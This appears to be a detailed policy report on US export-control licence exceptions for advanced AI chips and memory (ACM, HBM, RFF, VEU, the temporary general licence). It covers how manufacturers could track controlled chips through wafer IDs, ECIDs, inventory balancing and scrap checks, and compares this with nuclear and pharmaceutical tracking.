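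The same test also determines when exporters need a licence. Since November 2023, they have needed one to send advanced chips to any company that fails it, wherever the company operates. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to § 742.6 of the EAR. That section also contained the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied.

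BIS answered with guidance a year later, on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the requirement still applied in every destination outside the United States. The non-enforcement policy covered only destination-based controls, in transactions that did not involve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS issued the guidance in response to questions from industry, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

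NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* pointed out that it is unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained through their foreign subsidiaries that year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. If the requirement never lapsed, as BIS maintains, unlicensed shipments that year were violations. An exporter facing a penalty would surely reply that BIS's own announcement caused the confusion.

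The guidance allowed for licence exceptions, but ACM does not cover a company that fails the headquarters test, because paragraph (c) applies the same test. Another exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), can cover such companies, but it excludes 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centres, and the exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping.

### The duty to count

The whole tracking duty is in the two sentences of paragraph (e). Companies that export, reexport or transfer goods under ACM must have a "system of distribution" that shows how many controlled items have entered each facility and how many have since left. They must update these records at least every six months.

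The duty falls on the shipper, so a foundry that sends wafers to an outside packager must account for what later leaves the packager's facility. In practice, the foundry needs a contract that requires the packager to supply the figures. If the packager then sends finished processors to a test house under ACM, it has the same duty for what leaves the test house.

"The facility" fits the receiving facility better than the shipper's own building, because the wording refers to items "transferred to, and subsequently out" of it. It could also mean the shipper's building, which would make compliance much easier because each company would count only its own stock. But then nobody would have to count the chips leaving the last building before the sale, because a warehouse that delivers to customers is not using ACM for those deliveries.

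Counting the items is harder than it sounds, because a packaging plant does not send out the same things it takes in. By a standard geometric estimate, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's. Each H100 also needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For 100 wafers, the plant would receive:

counting each wafer as one item: 100 + 30,000 memory stacks = 30,100 items

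counting each die as one item: 6,000 + 30,000 memory stacks = 36,000 items

It would send out at most 6,000 processors. Paragraph (e) has no rule for converting one figure into another. In the EAR, "item" also includes software and technology. A company cannot sensibly count design files in and out of a building, because anyone with access can copy them.

Several other practical questions have no answer in the paragraph, or only an implied one.

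| Question | Position under paragraph (e) |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers or totals? | The duty concerns a "number", so totals appear to be enough |
| How to treat scrap and failed chips? | No rule on when a broken chip leaves the count, or on proof of its destruction |
| What format? | None prescribed |
| What if the figures do not match? | No margin of error, and no specific duty to investigate or tell BIS |
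| Is an independent audit necessary? | No |
| Must the company report to BIS? | Not routinely |

Whether the plant must record serial numbers matters most. If it records only totals, an employee could take 50 working processors and replace them with 50 failed ones without changing the count. Serial numbers would reveal the swap, but only if somebody checked them against the chips on the shelf.

BIS probably left routine reporting out of the ACM exception on purpose, because it wrote reporting duties into two other exceptions in the same rule. Under the exception for allied countries (AIA), the exporter had to get a certificate from the buyer, and also send it to BIS if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Under the exception for small orders (LPP), the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the buyer's certificate within 30 days of shipment. BIS estimated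 that the whole AI Diffusion Rule would add only 800 submissions, and noted that licence exceptions rarely require any. ACM users must keep their records for five years under the EAR's general rules, and BIS can ask to see them.

Six months is also a long interval for a busy plant. A plant that finishes 10,000 H100s a month would ship 60,000 between updates. Together, those chips would have nearly 80 times the computing power at which BIS's new rule requires a licence for data centres serving Chinese companies. By comparison, foundries report their sales to authorised designers every quarter. A company that updated its records twice a year would comply with paragraph (e), though companies have commercial reasons to count more often and many surely do.

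### From creation to survival

ACM took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The first version of ACM covered everything in 3A090, regardless of who had designed it. On 16 January, the foundry due diligence rule narrowed ACM's coverage of 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorised designers. BIS gave companies until 31 January to comply with that rule's requirements.

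The amendment removed a conflict between the two rules. Under the due diligence rule, a foundry that could not overcome the presumption had to treat a suspicious chip as 3A090.a. The first version of ACM would then have let the foundry send that chip to a private packager without a licence, whatever the designer's status, if the packager passed the headquarters test and the chip was bound for customers outside China.

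On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace it. BIS did this only in a press release, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, including the ACM exception. Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before the rules take effect.

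For manufacturers, the uncertainty about ACM mattered most in countries where the older licence requirement still applied, such as Vietnam. A company sending processors to a test plant there could cite an exception still in the regulations, but BIS had said it would withdraw the rule that created the exception and had not said whether it would keep ACM. The uncertainty hardly mattered for most plants in Malaysia or Singapore, because neither country was on the older list.

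BIS seemed close to formally ending the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2026. On 26 February, it sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", whose entry in the government's regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the final rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the law firm Miller & Chevalier published its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

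BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 but kept ACM. Morrison Foerster called the rescission, along with the decision to keep both ACM and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over AI chips, "a major development". ACM became more useful the same day because the licensing list grew by five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

### Declaring the exception to customs

A company exporting from the United States declares its use of ACM by entering the code C74 in the Automated Export System (AES), the government's electronic system for export declarations. The code was added to AES in January 2025. According to a notice to exporters, *New BIS License Types C73* (2025), AES returns a "fatal error" if the details do not fit the code. ACM must cover the product's classification, and the destination cannot be Macau or a D:5 country.

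These checks cannot establish whether a shipment qualifies. The notice lists all of 3A090 without the designer condition, and its destination test covers the recipient's country but not its owner. The exporter itself has to check the designer's status, the recipient's ownership and the shipment's purpose.

AES also covers only goods that leave the United States. Many of the shipments that ACM permits start elsewhere, such as in Taiwan or South Korea, and a reexport from Taiwan to Malaysia requires no AES filing. Since ACM requires no routine report either, BIS may have no record of the shipment unless it asks the company for one.

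### Three shipments

Each of these examples involves an Nvidia H100, so the chip's designer has approved status. The customers are outside China and are not Chinese-owned.

A foundry in Arizona can use licence exception ACM to send dies to an independent, privately owned packager in Penang, Malaysia, because packaging counts as production, the dies are eligible, and the packager meets both the private-sector and headquarters tests. The foundry enters C74 in AES and must be able to account for the dies that reach Penang and for what later leaves. If a Malaysian state fund controlled the packager, the foundry would need a licence. If the packager had an American parent, the foundry might not need ACM, because the new licence requirement for Malaysia exempts US-headquartered recipients if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS. ACM does not require these reports, so some exporters may prefer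 it even when both options are available.

Suppose a test house in Taiwan sends 5,000 finished processors to a warehouse run by a private Singaporean logistics company. The shipment qualifies for ACM as storage before delivery. There is no AES filing, and paragraph (a) sets no limit on how long the chips may stay. Later, 3,000 of them go to a server factory in Mexico and 2,000 to a Singaporean cloud company. The shipment to Mexico needs no licence, because Mexico is not on the licensing list. The delivery in Singapore needs one, because ACM does not cover transfers to an end user. The test house must be able to account for both departures, even if it has no further part in the sale. If the cloud company owned the warehouse and was storing spares for its own data centre, the original shipment would not have qualified, because the chips would already have reached their end user.

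If a manufacturer in Taiwan sends circuit boards carrying H100s to a server factory in Thailand whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, the shipment fails the headquarters test, even though the boards are eligible and the purpose is production. It would still fail if every finished server were going to an American customer, or if the factory were in Japan or Mexico. NAC is also unavailable because the H100 is a data-centre chip, so the manufacturer needs an individual licence.

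If the same boards had been shipped from California and the exporter had wrongly entered C74, the country and classification checks in AES would not have stopped the filing, because Thailand is an allowed destination for the code and 4A090 is an allowed classification.

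## How do other manufacturing authorisations record what moves?

License Exception ACM excludes China, but Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own chip plants there, and many other foreign companies buy parts, packaging or testing from suppliers there. BIS has allowed some of this work under four other permissions. They differ from ACM, and from each other, mainly in what the receiving plant must confirm and how much information BIS receives.

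### High-bandwidth memory sent for packaging

In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product in its own right. Chinese AI processors rely on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow China's attempts to build its own AI chip industry. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) introduced a licence requirement for HBM going to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The control covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that threshold.

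The same rule created BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, section 740.25 of the EAR, for American and allied companies that have chips packaged in China. The shipper must have its headquarters in the United States or a Country Group A:5 country, such as South Korea or Japan, and no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the shipper must send it straight to the packaging site. Distributors cannot take part, and other intermediaries can do so only if the packaging site has hired them to handle freight or customs. The exception also rules out any facility in a D:5 country that makes advanced chips.

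Only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre qualifies, which excludes all recent memory. An early HBM2 stack delivers 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimetres, or 2.8 per square millimetre. The stacks in Nvidia's H100 deliver well over 5. The finished chips must generally stay below the 3A090 thresholds too, so the exception cannot be used to make a current AI processor.

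What the companies must record depends on who owns the packaging site.

- **A packager from the United States or a partner country** (Country Group A:5 or A:6, which includes Taiwan) confirms in writing to the chip's producer that it has packaged the memory and sent the finished goods to the named designer. The confirmation does not have to give quantities.
- **Any other packager** sends the finished chips back to the company that shipped the memory. That company counts the stacks inside them, compares the total with the number it sent, and only then forwards the chips to the designer.

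If the two numbers differ by more than 1 per cent, the shipper must resolve a red flag. Until it does, it may not forward the chips or send more memory to that designer or packager. If it cannot resolve the red flag, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The report gives the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, the end use and the steps taken to find an explanation. BIS expected about ten of these reports a year.

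Suppose a memory maker sends 40,000 stacks to a Chinese packager for a chip that uses four. If 9,850 finished chips come back, they contain 39,400 stacks. The missing 600 are 1.5 per cent of the shipment, so the memory maker must investigate. If 9,950 chips come back, only 200 stacks are missing, or 0.5 per cent, and there is no red flag. But the regulation also requires the memory maker to confirm that the numbers match, which it could not truthfully do with 200 stacks missing. BIS presumably means 1 per cent to be the working tolerance, but the text does not specify this, or whether the tolerance applies to each shipment or to a running total. A packager that kept back 0.9 per cent of every batch might never cause a red flag.

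Some chips always fail during packaging. A plant that scraps 2 per cent of its output would raise a red flag with every batch, and the shipper would have to ask for scrap records or the failed chips. This is a nuisance for an honest packager, but it makes somebody account for the scrap, and ACM has no equivalent rule.

The count cannot show what happens to the memory after the finished chip reaches its buyer. BIS reasoned that once a stack is inside a larger product, the controls on that product are enough. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that companies were getting round the HBM controls by packaging the memory with a cheap logic die and weak solder, so that Chinese buyers could remove it. Every stack would still be in the package when the shipper counted it.

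The exception has no expiry date. A company loses the exception if it stops meeting the conditions or cannot explain a discrepancy.

### Equipment for older plants on the Entity List

Some Chinese chip plants are on the Entity List although they make only older kinds of chip. License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), section 740.26, lets suppliers send certain goods to such a plant without an individual licence if the plant's entry on the list refers to the exception. Only one organisation qualified when BIS created RFF in December 2024.

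The plant must not use the goods to make "advanced-node" chips. For logic chips, the threshold is the same as in the foundry due diligence rule. BIS also used that rule to change the test for working memory (DRAM). The old test used a measure of feature size, but manufacturers could raise memory density substantially without reducing feature size. The new test uses the area of each memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre.

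RFF excludes the chipmaking machines that BIS considers essential for advanced production. It also excludes spare parts for those machines, even if the plant already owns the machines. RFF removes only the licence requirement that comes from the plant's place on the Entity List, so a supplier must still apply for a licence if the goods need one for China in general.

In return for this rather narrow permission, the supplier has four reporting duties under BIS's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)*:

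| When | What the supplier tells BIS |
|---|---|
| 45 days before shipping | The plant's name and address, the goods, their price and the expected shipping date |
| Within 30 days of installing a machine | The plant's name and address, the machine and the installation date |
| Every 1 February | Confirmation that the plant is not using the installed machines for advanced-node chips |
| Within one business day of learning of it | That the plant has switched to advanced-node production |

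The yearly confirmations continue for as long as the supplier services the machines, and for at least five years after its last service. BIS expected 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 confirmations a year. It presumably expected fewer confirmations because some suppliers would cover several machines in one report.

These duties give BIS two dated records for each machine, one from before it left and one from after it arrived. If an advance notice has no matching installation report a year later, BIS has a reason to ask where the machine is. But the 30 days begin only when somebody installs the machine, so one that stays in its crate or goes to another plant has no deadline. Chemicals and spare parts require no installation report.

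The yearly confirmation depends on what the supplier can see. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers, who often know what a plant is producing. Several warning signs that BIS added to its general guidance in December 2024 also apply well to these plants. One is an order from an older plant for equipment designed for advanced chips, and another is a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work. If a passage or bridge connects an older plant to a building that makes advanced chips, the supplier must treat both as one facility unless it can show otherwise. BIS recommends that the supplier ask it for an advisory opinion.

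RFF has no end date either. BIS can close it to a plant by deleting the reference from the plant's Entity List entry.

### The temporary general licence for suppliers in China

A general licence works much like a licence exception. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security included a temporary general licence in its first AI chip rule to reduce the short-term effect on the supply chain. It allowed limited manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere. By December 2024 it had become two permissions, both in General Order No. 4.

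One authorisation for chipmaking equipment parts let suppliers in China receive certain less sensitive goods to develop or make those parts at the direction of a company from the United States or a partner country. The company giving the directions could not be majority-owned by a Chinese company, but the supplier could be Chinese-owned. An American toolmaker could therefore keep buying components from a Chinese supplier.

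The other permission covered AI chips and, from December 2024, HBM. It let foreign-owned plants in China assemble, inspect, test and distribute these products, as long as the final users were outside the restricted countries and were not owned by Chinese companies. BIS allowed products that contained HBM but were not themselves on the licence's list to be used anywhere, because some HBM goes into consumer electronics.

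Neither permission required a company to count goods in or out, so it did not have to show that the quantity entering a Chinese test house matched the quantity leaving. The company had to record who received the goods, at what address, and where the recipient had its headquarters. It also needed to know its customers to meet the condition about final users. It sent BIS no regular reports.

The permission for AI chips expired on 31 December 2025, under the end dates that BIS set in December 2024. BIS saw no need to extend it, because the companies concerned had obtained licences or validated end-user status. The permissions for HBM and equipment parts were to last until 31 December 2026, so they should still be in force for a few more weeks.

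The two permissions appear to have ended a year early. General Order No. 4 was in paragraph (d) of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, and by 22 May 2026 that paragraph contained only the word "Reserved", which marks an empty place in the regulations. The most likely cause is an oversight. In October 2023, when both permissions were due to end in 2025, BIS (2023) scheduled an amendment for 1 January 2026. The July 2024 version of the supplement already showed paragraph (d) as empty from that date. BIS extended the permissions five months later but apparently never cancelled the deletion. Another general order in the supplement still refers to the list of goods in the missing paragraph, which also suggests that the removal was unintended.

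Unless BIS has restored the text since May, no company can safely rely on the temporary general licence, whatever end date the December 2024 rule gives. If BIS pursued a company that had kept shipping in good faith, the company would have a sympathetic case for a lighter penalty, but it could not argue that it had permission. The safe course is to apply for a licence or get a written answer from BIS.

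Deleting the temporary general licence also affects License Exception HBM. A packager from a partner country could put HBM into a chip above the 3A090 thresholds only if the general licence allowed the work, so that is no longer possible. For AI chips, ACM now permits similar work in countries such as Vietnam, but not in China.

### Validated end-user status

US agencies granted validated end-user (VEU) status to particular plants after vetting them. Suppliers could then send those plants an agreed range of goods without individual licences. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment, software and technology into their Chinese plants. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. VEU records therefore covered machines and materials entering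 a plant, but not the chips leaving it.

The programme's terms are in section 748.15 of the EAR, within BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. They involved both ends of the shipment:

- The plant agreed in advance to on-site reviews by US officials.
- Before its first shipment, a supplier obtained a certificate from the plant about how it would use the goods.
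- The supplier gave the plant written notice of what it was shipping under the programme, so the plant could compare deliveries with the notices.
- The supplier reported its shipments to BIS once a year.
- Both companies kept records that BIS could review.

The End-User Review Committee, which also decides on approved chip designers, could change or withdraw a plant's status.

BIS announced the withdrawal in August 2025. It called the programme a loophole and objected mainly on grounds of competition, since no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. BIS's formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed three companies from the programme with effect from 31 December 2025: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary and Intel's former company in Dalian. SK Hynix also owned the Dalian company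 by then, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status on the same date.

The companies had 120 days to obtain licences. BIS said it intended to approve applications to keep the existing plants running, but not applications to expand them or upgrade their technology. Reuters reported around the turn of the year that all three companies had received annual licences for 2026. If so, they need new ones within weeks, and each renewal gives BIS a chance to change the terms.

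A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026), explains how the replacement works. The plant holds the licence, which its agent in the United States obtains from BIS. The plant gives each supplier the licence number, which begins with H, and any conditions that apply to that supplier. A supplier shipping from the United States then enters the number in its AES declaration, with the new code C79. The licence can cover every kind of controlled goods except the lithography machines with the shortest wavelengths, which are needed to make the most advanced chips, and goods that BIS controls because of missile technology or crime.

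BIS has not published the conditions in these licences, so outsiders cannot tell how the plants must keep their records or how often they report. But the new procedure helps with record-keeping, because a supplier cannot use the licence until the plant gives it the number. The plant should therefore have a full list of the companies shipping under the licence. BIS can compare that list with the AES filings, though not for goods shipped from Japan or the Netherlands.

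### What confirmation by the recipient adds

The table compares the four permissions with ACM. It shows VEU as it worked until the end of 2025 and the temporary general licence as it stood before it was deleted.

| Permission | What the companies count | How often | Who reports to BIS | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Controlled items entering and leaving each facility | At least every six months | Nobody, as a routine | BIS, by asking for the records |
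| HBM | Memory stacks sent and returned. A packager from a partner country only confirms delivery | With each return of finished chips | The shipper, if it cannot explain a gap of more than 1 per cent | BIS, by asking for the records |
| RFF | Each shipment and each installed machine | Before shipping, after installation and yearly | The supplier | BIS, by asking for the records. The supplier itself checks the plant's use |
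| Temporary general licence | Nothing | Never | Nobody | BIS, by asking for the records |
| VEU | Goods shipped to the plant | Yearly, with a notice to the plant about shipments | The supplier | US officials, at the plant |

ACM has the most explicit duty to keep a running count, but it does not specify where the figures must come from. Suppose a test house sends 1,000 processors to a warehouse and 40 disappear from the lorry. The test house's ledger shows 1,000 leaving. If the test house also records arrivals from its own dispatch note, the ledger will show 1,000 arriving and the books will balance. The loss shows up only when the warehouse counts what it received and somebody compares that count of 960 with the dispatch note.

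The sender's ledger also doesn't show when a whole consignment goes to the wrong address, because the dispatch note looks correct. But a delivery confirmation from the named designer's packager, or a report that a machine is running in the right plant, would be missing or false. Anyone expecting the document would easily notice if it was missing, while a false one would require a second person to lie and would give investigators a signed statement to use.

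Confirmation doesn't protect against a dishonest recipient, though. That is probably why BIS requires only a letter from packagers it trusts, but makes the others send the chips back. A company with the finished chips in its own building can count them without relying on anybody's word. But sending them back adds a journey for every chip, which would be costly and slow for a large AI processor that already passes through half a dozen plants.

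The 1 per cent tolerance would also need to be much tighter for AI processors than for old memory. At a plant that ships 60,000 H100s in six months, 1 per cent is 600 processors. Serial numbers would make a tolerance unnecessary, because the recipient could identify which chips had not arrived.

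## How does a factory account for every controlled chip?

License Exception ACM requires companies to count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, but lets them choose the method. Chip factories already have much of what they need, because they trace individual parts to find the causes of defects. When a processor fails in a data centre, an engineer wants to know which wafer it came from, which machines handled it and which other processors followed the same route. The factory can use the same records to work out how many chips should be in the building.

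### From wafer to server

A foundry processes wafers in lots, usually of 25. A laser marks each wafer with a unique code, typically 18 characters long, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. While a die remains on the wafer, its lot, wafer number, row and column are enough to identify it.

Dies look alike after a saw cuts the wafer apart, so for most digital chips, the factory writes each die's origin into the die itself while testing the wafer. This record, called an electronic chip identifier (ECID), sits in memory that the factory can write only once. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a typical ECID, a 64-bit number containing the lot, the wafer number and the die's two coordinates. A tester can later read the ECID through the chip's pins, but only when the chip has power. A 2013 engineering standard, IEEE 1149.1, set a general format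 for ECIDs. Manufacturers use them to trace failures in later tests back to the wafer, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2017).

The packager mounts the dies on a substrate, a small board that connects them to the outside. Gerard John of Amkor, one of the largest OSATs, told Semiconductor Engineering that each substrate arrives with a square code of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots. A camera scans the code at every stage, and the plant records the process and equipment used. The plant marks the finished package with a new code and links it to the substrate's code. Board and server makers then add their own serial numbers.

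| Stage | Identifier | Link to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Laser-marked code | The foundry's lot record |
| Die | ECID | Contains the lot, wafer number and position |
| Package | Code on the substrate, then on the finished package | The packager records which dies it put on which substrate |
| Board | Serial number | The board maker scans the packages it mounts |
| Server | Serial number | The server maker scans the boards it installs |

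Large manufacturers already use all of these identifiers for quality control or warranty work. The links between the identifiers are weaker, because each link is a database entry that someone has to make correctly, and the entries belong to different companies.

The electronics industry association SEMI publishes two standards for those links. E142 is a format for recording where each part sits, from a die on a wafer to a package on a circuit board. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that a plant can use it to connect the parts it ships to the parts it received. SEMI (2019) designed T23 for use between companies. This standard sets minimum requirements for one traceable identifier per device, from manufacture to the final system, and works with both ECIDs and package codes.

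The industry has been slow to adopt E142. OSATs have thin profit margins and were reluctant to pay for it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*. Most chip companies built their own tracing systems, which typically do not share data along the whole supply chain. Huntley, who chairs SEMI's task forces on these standards and works for a company that sells E142 systems, told the magazine that some firms are now losing business because they lack one.

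Even a plant that follows the standard can link a package to the wrong die, because the machine that tests a wafer may number the rows and columns differently from the machine that picks up the dies. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) describes a proposed method for converting between the two numbering systems. SEMI planned to vote on it in August and September 2026.

Export controls also depend on who holds the chips at each point, but E142 mainly covers how parts fit together. SEMI began drafting a chain-of-custody standard to stop counterfeits, but decided to build agreement among companies and other standards bodies first.

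### Balancing the books

Identifiers show which chips a plant handled. To find out whether any are missing, the plant compares its stock with this sum:

expected closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded scrap

A packager needs two such accounts, one for dies and one for packages, because it turns dies into packages. When it starts a package, it subtracts the dies used from the first account and adds one package to the second.

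A hypothetical packager makes a processor with two dies. It begins the month with 2,000 dies and no packages, receives another 50,000 dies, and starts and finishes 24,000 packages. It scraps 960 of those packages and ships 22,500.

Dies: 2,000 + 50,000 − (24,000 × 2) = 4,000

Packages: 0 + 24,000 − 22,500 − 960 = 540

The staff count 500 packages on the shelves. Another 40, containing 80 dies, are missing. The missing packages are only 0.17 per cent of those started, and most of the possible explanations are innocent.

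| Possible cause | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Somebody miscounted the shelves | A second count by another person |
| The plant started only 23,960 packages | 80 extra dies in the store, or 4,080 in all |
| The packages are in a tester, a repair area or a laboratory | Equipment logs and a search of the building |
| Staff scrapped 1,000 packages but recorded 960 | 40 extra packages among the scrap |
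| The plant shipped 22,540 packages | The customer's own count on arrival |
| A lorry left before the count, but a clerk entered the shipment afterwards | A dispatch note with a later date |
| Somebody stole them | Nothing directly, once the other causes are ruled out |

Suppose a plant's count is forty packages short. If the plant tracks only totals, its staff can't tell which packages are missing and have to work through every possibility. If it tracks serial numbers, they can take the list of packages started and cross off every one that was shipped, scrapped or found on the shelf. The forty serial numbers left are the missing packages, and the last scan of each shows where it was and when. Staff would need to investigate differently if all forty disappeared after the same scan on the same night than if they disappeared one at a time.

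Staff also have to believe the accounts when they show a discrepancy. In 2005 the operators of THORP, a plant at Sellafield in England that reprocessed nuclear fuel, discovered that 83,000 litres of radioactive solution containing about 19 tonnes of nuclear material had leaked from a broken pipe into a steel-lined cell, where it stayed. In the summer of 2004 the plant's accounts had shown a difference slightly outside the normal range between what one part of the process sent and what the next received, and in March 2005 they showed a large discrepancy. Staff put it down to an error in a complicated calculation. They sent in a camera in April, perhaps nine months after the leak began, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The investigators found that people at every level had thought a loss of that size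 impossible in such a modern plant.

A discrepancy of forty packages is far easier to explain away than one of 19 tonnes of nuclear fuel. A sensible rule for a chip plant would be to keep a discrepancy open until somebody finds the packages or the error, and to have someone other than the ledger keeper decide when to close it.

### False scrap and substitution

A thief with access to the records could hide a theft by recording working packages as failures. Suppose only 720 packages had failed, but an employee recorded 960 and took 240 working ones, equal to one per cent of starts. The equation would still give 540, so the books would balance if there were 540 packages on the shelf. If the packages were as powerful as Nvidia's B200, which also has two dies, the stolen ones would fill 30 servers of eight processors each.

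If 240 stolen packages out of 24,000 are recorded as scrap, the totals show only a scrap rate of 4 per cent instead of 3. An increase like that may well have an innocent cause, because failures come in clusters, and one badly adjusted machine can ruin a whole batch. If each package had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing, the number of failures would usually fall within about 50 of 720, and an extra 240 would stand out. If the thefts began with the first batches of a new product, the plant would take 4 per cent to be normal. Thefts at wafer testing would be even easier to hide, because large dies fail more often than finished packages.

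Serial numbers can help expose false scrap records if the plant links them to its test results. A package that passed its final test on Tuesday and appears in the scrap record on Wednesday needs an explanation. An employee who can also alter the test results could defeat this check, so the plant needs physical evidence too. It can keep failed packages until a second person has counted them and watched them being destroyed, or compare its scrap record with the number of packages a recycling company received.

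Chips that really did fail testing can also be diverted. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering that a previous employer found that a batch of returned devices had failed testing somewhere in the supply chain, and that somebody had picked them up and sold them. A large AI processor that fails its test may have only a few faulty circuits or run slightly below its advertised speed, so a buyer who cannot lawfully get a perfect one may still want it.

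Failed packages can also take the place of stolen ones. If an employee swaps 40 good packages on the shelf for 40 from the scrap bin, a count still gives 540. Two other checks could expose the swap:

- **Scanning the package codes.** The scanner finds 40 codes that the plant has already recorded as scrap, unless the thief has copied the codes of the good packages onto the failed ones.
- **Reading the ECIDs.** The dies inside do not match the package codes. But the plant has to put each package into a tester, and some failed chips will not respond at all.

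Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that someone may also be able to copy or tamper with an ECID. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is harder to fake. One common kind uses ordinary memory on the chip. When the chip powers on, tiny manufacturing variations determine whether each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, producing a different pattern on every chip. The factory records this pattern once and can compare it later. Most plants probably don't need a PUF for stock-taking, because a thief who has to forge package codes, scrap records and test results already runs a considerable risk of being caught, and a customer who receives 40 dead processors will complain.

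### How long a loss can go unseen

If a plant checks its inventory records against a physical count every six months, a theft the day after a count can stay hidden for about 180 days. Monthly counts reduce that maximum to about 30 days. If thefts are spread evenly over time, the average delay is half the maximum, or about three months with six-monthly counts and two weeks with monthly counts.

Longer intervals between counts also allow more packages to disappear before a count reveals the loss. A thief taking 40 packages a month would have 240 by the first count if the plant counts every six months, compared with 40 if it counts monthly. A theft discovered early is easier to investigate, because employees remember what happened and the plant may still have camera footage.

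These figures depend on somebody counting the stock. ACM requires a plant to update its records every six months but does not mention a physical count. A plant that updates its records without counting the stock could miss the loss indefinitely.

Counting more often does little to stop working packages from being falsely recorded as scrap, because the books still balance. If one per cent of starts were falsely scrapped, the hypothetical packager would lose 1,440 working packages in six months, whether it counted monthly or half-yearly. Monthly figures would at least show when the scrap rate rose, which a single half-yearly total would obscure.

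### What nuclear plants and pharmacies record

Nuclear plants use the same balance equation. They divide their sites into areas and compare how much material should be in each area, according to their records, with how much is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". Operators expect some difference when they handle liquids and powders, because no measurement is exact. For separate items, the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* says the difference should be zero and any other result calls for investigation. Packaged chips are separate items, so measurement error is a weak justification for giving them a percentage tolerance like the one BIS allows for high-bandwidth memory.

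Among nuclear facilities, American power stations have had the problem closest to a packager's. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined three plants that had reported missing spent fuel. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies of 36 to 289 rods. In all three cases, the missing fuel was loose rods or pieces of rod that workers had removed from an assembly. One plant found its missing pieces three months later, elsewhere in its own storage pool, but another never found its missing fuel.

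The regulator required a physical inventory every year but did not specify how to do it. Some plants checked the serial numbers of their assemblies, while others only reviewed paperwork in an office. No rule specifically required them to track individual rods. Chip plants face a similar problem, because an identifier on a larger unit no longer tracks the parts once somebody takes the unit apart. Dies are cut from wafers, packages can come off boards for repair, and boards come out of servers, so a plant needs a new entry each time it separates a part.

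Medicine laws require far more items to be tracked, but with less information about each. In the European Union, every pack of prescription medicine carries a unique code and a seal that shows tampering. The manufacturer uploads the code to a shared database, and the pharmacy scans the pack and cancels its code when dispensing the medicine. Scanning a pack with an unknown or already cancelled code triggers an alert. The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year from more than 145,000 pharmacies and other users, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*.

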